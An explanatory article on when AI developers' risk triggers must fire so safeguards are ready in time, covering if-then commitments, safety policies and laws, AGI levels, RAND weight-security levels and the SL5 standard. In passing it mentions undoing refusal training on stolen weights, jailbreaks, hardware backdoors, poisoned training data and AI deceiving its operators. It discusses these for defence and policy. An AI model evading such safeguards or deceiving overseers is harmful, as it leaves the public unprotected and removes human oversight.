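# Safeguard lead time: how early AI risk triggers must fire

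## What is a risk trigger, and why does the time to build safeguards matter?

A risk trigger is an observation or prediction about an AI model that commits the model's developer to start work on a safeguard or switch one on. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk from a model, such as a filter on its use or protection against theft. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers have published policies with such triggers since 2023, mainly because a capable enough model could help people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

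Some safeguards take months or years to build. A safeguard's lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it works. A developer that starts building only after a test finds the dangerous capability will have a model with that capability but no protection until the safeguard is finished.

### Model weights and capability tests

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computers can run the model outside the developer's control.

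Developers therefore need two sorts of safeguard. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of a model. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, use other AI systems to watch for such requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge altogether. Security safeguards protect the model's weights from theft, and RAND, a research institute, grades them on a five-level scale. Even strong deployment safeguards are of little help once the weights have leaked. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, points out that anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the refusal training. Researchers had by then done this cheaply to Meta's Llama 2 models.

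Developers find out whether a model needs these safeguards by running capability evaluations, which test what the model can do. The ideal test for weapons would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment and access to the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but the Carnegie Endowment primer describes some substitutes. Participants can attempt the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which is expensive and slow. Human experts can also play the part of a future model over chat, which shows where advice helps most. In 2024, the most common method was simply to ask the model biology or chemistry questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the dangerous capability, but a pass doesn't show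 whether the model has it.

Errors in these tests change when a trigger fires. Testers who prompt a model badly, or give it too few tools, will underestimate it, and the trigger fires late. The trigger fires early if a model looks more capable than it is because it has memorised similar questions. Developers also test in rounds, and a model can gain a capability between two rounds. This gap, measured in time or in growth in computing power, is called the evaluation interval.

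### The if-then commitment

The primer defines an if-then commitment (a term from another paper) as a developer's promise to have safeguard Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or development if necessary to do so.

The primer's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" part is a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The primer's notes suggest, as rough numbers, a chance of success above 10 percent for someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Under the "then" part, the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from extracting such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot meet these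 conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

"Must be in place" fixes the date by which the safeguard has to exist, but not when work on it has to start. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes two ways of dealing with this. One is a roadmap, in which a company predicts when models with the capability will arrive and staffs its teams to be ready by then. There is some sign that the commitments have this effect. Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of finishing ASL-3, the set of safeguards it activated in May 2025, before it had models that required them. The other way is a safety buffer, in which the "then" part of the commitment applies when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

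Developers usually tie the "if" to capability, as a compromise between computing power and risk itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compared the main options in a brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Computing power is easy to measure but a poor proxy for danger, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less of it. A limit on risk itself, such as a maximum probability of some number of deaths, would be the most direct option. Aviation regulators use limits of that kind, but AI has no comparable record of past failures from which to estimate the probabilities.

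The compromise leaves less time to build safeguards, though the brief does not discuss this. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it begins, but can measure a capability only once the model at least partly exists. A trigger based only on measured capability therefore gives little or no warning, unless the developer sets it well below the level that matters.

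### From company policies to law

Anthropic published the first policy of this type on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said it had promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models outpaced its safety procedures. A week later, the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, explained the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). To keep protections ahead of capabilities, a developer should state which capabilities it can handle with its present protections, how it will test for more dangerous ones, and what it will do if they appear before the protections improve. METR thought that adequate protection against the most extreme capabilities, such as automating AI research, might need advances in basic science that would take a long and hard-to-predict time.

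OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, found that these policies share two parts, capability levels that the company presumes to be too dangerous without further protection and a promise to add the protection or stop. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies, and four more joined later. Seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated since).

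Legislators then adopted the format. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act agree to define risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the law requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before release, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

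New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, then had it amended to match California's law more closely (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

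New York's Act keeps much of the old voluntary design. It covers models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the measures they apply in response. If a company fails to follow its own framework, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But the company still chooses the thresholds, and the New York State Senate text sets no date by which work on a safeguard must have begun. Under that text, companies are to apply safeguards based on their assessments, so they can test a model before they start building the safeguards it needs.

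### Three moments that often run together

A promise to have safeguards in time involves three separate moments:

- The trigger fires, and work on the safeguard begins.
- The safeguard is ready, meaning that it works.
- A model crosses the risk threshold, the capability level at which the safeguard must already be in place.

Risk triggers are easy to confuse with risk limits, partly because "threshold" can mean either. The Frontier Model Forum brief uses the word for the point at which a model deserves a closer look and also for the boundary of acceptable risk. There is no reason for the two to sit at the same capability level. Amazon's policy, as METR quotes it, commits the company to applying safeguards once evaluations show that a model has crossed a critical threshold. Read on its own, that sentence puts the trigger at the limit and implies that the company can apply safeguards immediately.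 Google DeepMind separates the two, using "alert threshold" for a test result that is meant to come before the critical level.

Suppose a safeguard has a lead time of twelve months, and the developer sets the trigger exactly at the risk threshold.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Tests find the dangerous capability in the developer's new model. The model has crossed the risk threshold, the trigger fires, and work on the safeguard begins. |
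| 1 March 2027 to 1 March 2028 | The model exists and the safeguard does not. |
| 1 March 2028 | The safeguard works. |

The gap is twelve months, the full lead time. If the trigger had fired on 1 September 2026, the safeguard would have been ready on 1 September 2027, and the gap would have been six months. To avoid a gap entirely, the trigger would have had to fire by 1 March 2026. This example is optimistic because it assumes that the tests catch the capability on the day it appears and that the engineers start work the same day.

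The developer can also close the gap by keeping the model from users until March 2028, so that nobody can misuse it through the developer's own service. But if the missing safeguard is security, withholding the model is not enough, because the weights can be stolen from the company's servers as soon as the model exists. METR therefore proposed that a developer without adequate deployment safeguards should not deploy the model, even internally. If its security is inadequate, METR proposed that it protect the weights as well as it can and build no further models with such capabilities until that is fixed.

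Many companies have accepted some version of this in principle. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. These counts may be out of date, since the companies revise their policies often. The comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1.

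### The cost of being early

The Frontier Model Forum argued in its 2025 brief that companies and regulators should set thresholds before development, so that they can deal with hazards before these materialise. It wrote that this matters especially for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks, which may take "significant resources and lead-time to address in advance of deployment". The admission carries some weight because the Forum represents the companies that would have to pay. But the brief does not estimate how long any safeguard takes or specify how far below the danger a threshold should be set.

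Developers could avoid being late by starting on every safeguard today, but they would then spend money and scarce engineering time on protection against capabilities that might be years away, or that might arrive in a form the safeguard does not fit. Switching a safeguard on early also burdens users. METR expected the capabilities that help with bioweapons to arrive together with ones that help medical research, and a crude filter will block some of both. It also worried about tests that constantly raise false alarms. If a safeguard is late, the harm falls mostly on people outside the company, who had no say in where it put the trigger.

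The need for lead time also somewhat weakens the political case for if-then commitments. Both METR and the Carnegie Endowment primer recommended these commitments as a compromise between people who think dangerous capabilities are close and people who doubt they will ever arrive. The doubters could agree because, if they were right, the commitment would require little more than running some tests. That holds as long as the expensive work of building safeguards starts only after a test has found the danger. If a trigger fires a year or more ahead, that work starts before anyone has demonstrated the capability, and the doubters will reasonably want to know why it could not have waited.

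## Why do descriptive AGI levels need no lead time?

Some scales of AI capability avoid this dispute because they only describe how advanced a system is, and nobody has to do anything when a model reaches a new level. Most of these descriptive scales track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Their numbered levels look much like the capability levels in safety policies, so the two are easy to confuse.

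### Two ladders

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes rating AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks, rated as either narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as superhuman but narrow. The chatbots of September 2023 counted as general but only "emerging", because they were competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple code, and weaker at most others.

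OpenAI showed employees its own five-level AGI scale in July 2024. Bloomberg reproduced the document, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels' definitions.

| Level | Google DeepMind's ladder | OpenAI's ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | (none) |
| 1 | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Chatbots: conversational language |
| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Reasoners: human-level problem-solving |
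| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Agents: systems that can take actions |
| 4 | Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Innovators: AI that can aid in invention |
| 5 | Superhuman: better than every human | Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization |

The same level number means different capabilities on the two scales, because Google DeepMind defines its levels by percentile and OpenAI defines its levels by kind of work. According to Quartz, an OpenAI Level 2 system solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools, and a Level 3 system can act for a user over several days. Fortune (2024) asked where superintelligence, the top level on Google DeepMind's scale, would fit on OpenAI's.

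Neither ladder requires a developer to do anything at any level. According to the Bloomberg report that OODA Loop (2024) excerpted, OpenAI created its levels to track its progress and help explain its thinking about safety, and planned to share them with investors. The five definitions do not mention any safeguards. Morris and colleagues added a separate scale of autonomy, from AI as a tool to AI as a fully independent agent, and gave example risks for each step, such as over-reliance at the bottom and misalignment at the top. They did not specify what anyone must do about these risks. They noted that Anthropic's policy, which came out at about the same time, does set containment and deployment measures for each of its AI Safety Levels.

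Later work has refined the measurement but kept it descriptive. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 to treating generality as a choice between narrow and general, and proposed five levels of it instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the paper by Morris and colleagues, replaces the single scale with a profile of strengths and weaknesses. It splits intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reports what share of a human sample a system outperforms on each. Like the earlier levels, the profile requires no response.

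### Why a late label leaves nobody unprotected

A safeguard needs lead time because it must be ready by the time a model crosses its risk threshold. Descriptive AGI levels don't require anything to be ready when a model reaches them, so no work has to start early, and a model can become "Expert" at any time without anyone breaking a commitment.

Suppose a model reaches the 90th percentile on most tasks in January 2027, but evaluators only confirm it in July. For six months, public descriptions of the model are wrong. This may mislead investors and journalists, but the evaluators can correct the label in July and backdate it to January. If protection against theft is six months late, however, the damage may be permanent, because a thief who copies the weights in March still has them when the protection arrives in July.

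The model in this example may be dangerous between January and July, but labeling it on time would not have made it safer, because the label doesn't trigger any safeguards.

A good description and a good trigger should therefore handle uncertainty differently. Burnell and colleagues want private test questions, independent third-party audits, and a comparison group of adults that represents the population. These take time to arrange, but a description loses little by waiting for them. A developer with a safeguard to build may have to act on weaker evidence and accept some false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that if-then thresholds should prevent both premature and delayed investment in safeguards. Descriptive levels don't have to balance the two because they don't call for any investment.

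### OpenAI's research intern

A company can turn a descriptive level into a goal with a date. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the first goal met. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher is due by March 2028 and would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

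OpenAI used its own measurements to decide that it had met the intern goal, and a stricter judge might have decided that it hadn't. In the preceding six months, humans had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If OpenAI had withheld the label until December, it would have missed a public target, but nobody would have been less safe, because no safeguard was due when the goal was met. A dated goal makes a company start work early, but that work goes into building the capability. If the capability is delayed, the people who build safeguards have more time.

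The automated researcher is a harder case, because safety policies treat the same capability as a danger. The Frontier Model Forum's report on thresholds lists full automation of AI research among the risks that such policies cover, since AI could then improve faster than anyone can govern it. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It promises to slow down or stop if it cannot make a system safe enough, but doesn't tie any particular safeguard to March 2028. If it did, the date would become a deadline for that safeguard too. Work on a safeguard that takes eighteen months to build would have had to start by September 2026, the month OpenAI announced the intern.

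The same post describes a trigger that did have consequences. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, as defined in its Preparedness Framework. That was enough for OpenAI to require researchers to run Astra only in research environments with higher security, and whether Astra counted as an intern made no difference. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the training work OpenAI analysed. OpenAI could apply the restriction quickly, presumably because it already had such environments.

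### The AGI clause

For several years, the AGI label also had contractual consequences. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and under their agreement it would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording over the years. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a contract. In 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

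In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft handed the decision to an independent expert panel, which would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030.

These effects needed no building time, because a payment or a right can end on the day the panel decides. If the panel had verified AGI four months late, OpenAI would have paid Microsoft for four months too long, and Microsoft would have seen research methods it was no longer entitled to. The companies could have corrected the payments afterwards. Knowledge of the methods would have been harder to take back, but starting engineering work earlier would not have helped.

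Microsoft might still have wanted to prepare for losing access to OpenAI's research by developing its own models, which takes years. That preparation would have had a lead time, but only because Microsoft needed the models ready by the day the AGI label was applied. The October 2025 terms allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. They also extended its rights to models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails", which OpenAI's announcement did not define. If the companies had needed to build new guardrails, that work would also have had a lead time.

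The clause now appears to be gone. OpenAI (2026) announced new terms on 27 April, under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison takes the quoted words to mean that the clause no longer exists, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone.

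### When a level gains a safeguard

A descriptive measure can become a risk threshold later. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as the shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, with lower being better, and does not by itself require anyone to act. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones.

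A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on a series of capability thresholds and show they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

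Suppose AI companies agreed that nobody may train a model with a perplexity below 5 on a fixed set of texts without showing that people can monitor it. A perplexity of 5 would then be a risk threshold, and monitoring would be the safeguard. If it takes a year to develop monitoring that works on such models, the companies would have to start a year before they expect to reach 5. This lead time would come from the requirement to have the safeguard ready, since perplexity would be measured the same way as before.

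If a company that started work on a safeguard late actually waited at the limit, it would lose time without reducing the public's protection. Constantin notes that OpenAI's post does not specify who would check, what would happen to a company that broke the rules, or where the first limit should be. Without a limit and a specific safeguard, nobody can calculate when work on the safeguard would have to begin.

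Google DeepMind's AGI levels could change in the same way. Morris and colleagues suggested that an AGI test could include items matched to Anthropic's safety levels, which would connect the AGI levels to specific risks and protective measures. Some AGI levels would then have lead times, each equal to the time needed to build the safeguard for that level.

### Can planners use a descriptive ladder?

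Descriptive levels can still help people prepare for AI risks. Morris and colleagues expect shared definitions to help with risk assessment and give policymakers clear criteria. They also predict which problems will come at which level. For example, "Expert" AGI would probably cause job losses across many industries, and the most extreme risks, such as an AI that deceives its operators, are most likely to emerge from "Virtuoso" upward. These predictions give a labour ministry a better idea of what to prepare for than knowing only that AI is improving.

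That helps, but the ministry still doesn't know when to begin. It would first have to choose a safeguard, such as an insurance scheme for office workers who lose their jobs to AI, and then estimate its lead time. If legislation, staff and computer systems take three years, the ministry needs a sign that appears at least three years before "Expert" AGI does. If it waits for the "Expert" label, the scheme will arrive three years late, even if the label is accurate.

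A system that improves step by step will be "Competent" before it is "Expert", but the lower level works as a warning sign only if the step to the next one takes at least three years. Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be uneven, and that a system able to learn new skills may reach the next level much faster.

For weapons and cyberattacks, a general level may miss the danger altogether, because it depends on performance across most tasks while an attacker needs help with only a few. Morris and colleagues say that a Level 1 general system may perform at Level 2 or even 3 on some tasks, and they mention strong chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning as a combination that may be dangerous. A model could therefore cross a risk threshold for chemical weapons while its AGI level stays the same. Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks count and what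 share of them a system must pass, so two careful evaluators could give different dates for the same level.

The ten separate scores that Burnell and colleagues propose would show more of this unevenness. But a high score for memory or attention is weak evidence of whether a model can guide an amateur through growing a pathogen. Burnell and colleagues also say that the scores cannot replace tests of a system in the setting where people will use it. To start work on a safeguard against weapons in time, a developer needs an early sign of the specific capability it guards against and a realistic estimate of how long the safeguard will take.

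## How long do safeguards take to build?

Published estimates range from about a year for the most urgent steps against theft of a model's weights to five years for some of the research needed to protect them from the strongest states. Nearly all are judgements that experts made before anyone had done the work. The most complete record of finished work is for ASL-3, a safeguard standard that Anthropic defined in September 2023 and activated 20 months later.

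### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources and describes a security level (SL) that should stop each group. The researchers interviewed about thirty experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and listed the minimum measures for each level. Each level also requires everything in the levels below it.

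| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers in guarded data centres, encryption keys in a managed system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disloyal employees | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, elite outside teams that try to break in |
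| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that protect data while processing it, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, hardware only from extremely reliable sources, eight independent layers of security |

The scale covers only theft, so filters on use have a lead time of their own.

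### Why higher levels take longer

At the lower levels, a company mostly changes its settings and policies and buys existing products. Using a modern cloud provider gets it a good part of SL1. SL2 needs no new inventions, but the company has to apply ordinary good practice everywhere, because a thief could steal the weights from one forgotten copy on a badly protected machine.

SL3 changes how people work, because fewer employees may access the weights and those who do must use software that makes copying difficult. Some experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. Even so, RAND judged that a company could take most of the urgent steps within about a year if it made them a priority. These steps include moving all copies of the weights to a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number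 of people with access.

From SL4 upward, a company can no longer rely on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, such as where it limits outgoing data. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a written answer takes up a few kilobytes. If data can leave the system at no more than one megabyte per second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, and the defenders have that long to notice. The same limit allows more than 100 answers of a thousand words each every second.

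A company can set a limit like this in software, but an attacker who takes over the software can lift it. At SL4, hardware has to enforce the limit, so the company must obtain special equipment and may have to change how its data centres are set up. Some of the experts thought such limits were very useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and seriously harmed it.

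SL5 needs components that nobody could buy in 2024, such as a hardened device that would run an AI model without exposing its weights, similar to the devices companies use to protect encryption keys. RAND concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", that companies would probably need help from national security agencies, and that some of the work might take years.

RAND generally advised companies to finish one level before spending heavily on the next. But it said a company that has to move up several levels within a few years should identify the slow measures from the higher levels and start on them at once. If the company worked through the levels strictly in order, it would start the slowest work last.

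The time to reach SL5 also depends on what SL5 requires. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were far apart on SL5. Their opinions ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. If the first view is right, the lead time for protection against states is fairly short, but if the second is right, no trigger could fire early enough.

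Companies do not publish their security level, so it is hard to tell how fast they move up. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in a February 2024 talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most AI companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If both guesses are roughly right, a very well-funded industry moved up less than one level in more than a year. But two informal guesses by different people are weak evidence of a trend.

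### Is SL5 still impossible?

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report, wrote that the United States was still years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. He said that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the best attackers, and he proposed a two-to-three-year national programme to develop the missing tools.

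A year later, the technical obstacle was smaller. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 data centre that companies or governments could build now with proven technology. The design splits the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods for the most sensitive components, proving mathematically that each one meets its specification.

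Under this design, the software is fixed, few people may enter, and the data centre has little connection to the outside world. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not as a general replacement for commercial data centres. It protects models that have finished training, so a company that trains a model in an ordinary data centre and then moves it into a secure one leaves the weights exposed throughout training.

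RAND's 2024 conclusion is therefore out of date for running a finished model under these restrictions. But the paper recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so the centre still has to be built.

### Where the five-year figure comes from

People often say that SL5 would take five years. The figure appears in a talk by Ladish, who said RAND's report suggested that some of the necessary research and development might take "as long as five years". He was describing the short interim report from 2023, because RAND had not yet published the final version. He also said he did not know enough to judge whether the figure was right, and hoped somebody would prove it wrong.

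In the talk, five years was an upper estimate for part of the research needed to achieve SL5. An automatically generated summary under the published talk omits both qualifications, stating that achieving SL5 could take five years of research and development. The talk's estimate also excluded constructing buildings and replacing chips, some of which could happen at the same time as the research.

RAND's final report does not repeat the five-year figure in its chapter on security levels or in its conclusion, which says only that some efforts may require years. The figure is best treated as an early, second-hand estimate for the slowest research, not as a measured lead time for SL5 as a whole.

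### What companies cannot add late

The SL5 Task Force has published the most detailed list of safeguards that are slow to build. It is a nonprofit that started in March 2025 and brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only measures that companies have to plan years ahead. The standard is designed to defend against an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

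The Task Force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Those dates are goals rather than forecasts, and fall roughly three to four years after the Task Force's founding. The draft explains why work on each item has to start early, but does not estimate how long any of them takes.

**Buildings.** Every system with a network path to the protected models must be inside what the standard calls a red zone. These zones follow the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and shielding contains the computers' faint electromagnetic signals, which an attacker can use to reconstruct data. A company can add locks and cameras to a finished data centre, but to add shielding it may have to rebuild rooms that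 are already full of expensive machines.

The standard may also affect how large a site has to be. Machines that work directly with a protected model's weights belong in isolated enclaves, each inside a single facility. A company may have enclaves at several sites but may not connect them directly by network, so large transfers between them must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres. A company that planned to spread its training over several medium-sized sites might need a single large one instead, and it could not get the land and electricity for that at short notice.

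Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them, and then full-scale construction costing tens of billions of dollars. Each step depends on the one before, so the times add up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that securing facilities and hardware supply chains "would likely take years". Neither source gives the number of years needed to build a facility.

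**Chips.** AI models run on accelerators, specialised chips that sit inside an ordinary host computer. If the host can read the accelerator's memory, a hacker who controls the host can read the weights. The standard therefore requires accelerators that block the host from reading their memory, decrypt data only inside themselves, encrypt what they send to each other and resist physical tampering. Current products don't meet these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on the host's main processor, and the manufacturer's security model doesn't cover physical attacks.

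Engineers have to include these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A company that asks for them after a chip is on sale must wait for a later generation. It also needs enough influence over the manufacturer to get them into the next design, so Thiergart and colleagues urge companies to make their requests while the architecture can still be changed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. It estimates two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time until they have largely replaced the old ones. The paper is about checking whether countries keep an agreement on AI, so its chips would do a somewhat different job from the safeguards discussed here. A company that needs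 secure chips for only one data centre might also finish sooner, because it would not have to wait for chips to be replaced worldwide.

A company may be able to save time by letting its accelerators run only a small set of programs that it has checked for ways to leak data, instead of waiting for better chips. It would not need the manufacturer's help, but it would have to do more complicated engineering itself and would not get the protection against physical tampering that a new chip could provide.

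**Staff.** The standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Applicants for the top levels fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company interviews them and their references. Only people at the highest level may enter a red zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. If a company began vetting on the day a test found a dangerous capability, it would have hardly anyone cleared to work in its secure building.

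Money may not speed up vetting much. Laws in California and Illinois restrict how far employers can monitor their staff, and private companies cannot look into everything a government can. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. If it can't, companies will need government contracts or new legal powers, which would take time to legislate. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart called US clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry, though she did not say how long they take. She also pointed out that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens.

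**Suppliers.** Someone who alters a chip at the factory can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. The standard requires companies to keep lists of approved manufacturers, inspect components and write security duties into contracts that also bind the suppliers' own suppliers. Much of this has to happen before a purchase, because inspectors can examine installed chips but can't supervise their manufacture after the fact.

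Ladish recounts that Chinese attackers stole many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter by first breaking into less secure companies that worked on it. Moving all production of AI hardware to the United States would reduce the risk of attacks through suppliers, but Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time for that and that companies would need other controls to compensate.

Nobody can say how early companies should start work on one of the standard's requirements. They are supposed to screen all outside data before their models use it, because attackers can hide harmful patterns in training data. They can set up a quarantine area and hire reviewers on a normal schedule, but Thiergart and colleagues regard reliable detection as an open research problem that needs breakthroughs.

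### Secrets that are not in the weights

Protecting the weights does not protect the methods that produced them. A rival who learns how a company trains its models may be able to build a similar one without stealing the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five levels to this problem and identifies 44 ways such knowledge could leak. A limit on outgoing data does little to prevent these leaks, because a useful idea may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation.

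The main proposed remedy is to divide knowledge among employees so that few people know a complete method. The lower levels mostly extend what companies already do. The top two levels might require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work, and some of these measures could require years of preparation and government support. Researchers who are used to discussing everything with their colleagues would also have to change their habits, which is hard to do in an emergency.

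### How independent are these estimates?

The sources agree that the highest level of security takes years to reach, but they are less independent than they look. Nevo led RAND's 2024 report, wrote the proposal for a national sprint and co-wrote the report on algorithmic insights. The Task Force took its definition of SL5 from RAND. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, advised both RAND and the Task Force. Ladish discussed the subject with RAND's authors before his talk.

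These people know the subject unusually well, since several of them have run security at the companies in question. They also tend to want more spending on security, which could lead them to favour longer estimates. A record of how long comparable work took, broken down by task, would be better evidence, but no commercial project at the highest security levels has been finished.

### What Anthropic had to build for ASL-3

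Filters on a model's use need no new buildings or chips, so they should be faster to build. The best case for testing this is ASL-3, the safeguards Anthropic meant for models that might help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 also included stronger security for model weights, though, so it doesn't test filters alone.

The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check what users type and what the main model writes, and block dangerous exchanges. They have to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Anthropic also needed rules on which customers could get exemptions, monitoring for attempts at misuse, and better protection of the model's weights, including limits on outgoing data.

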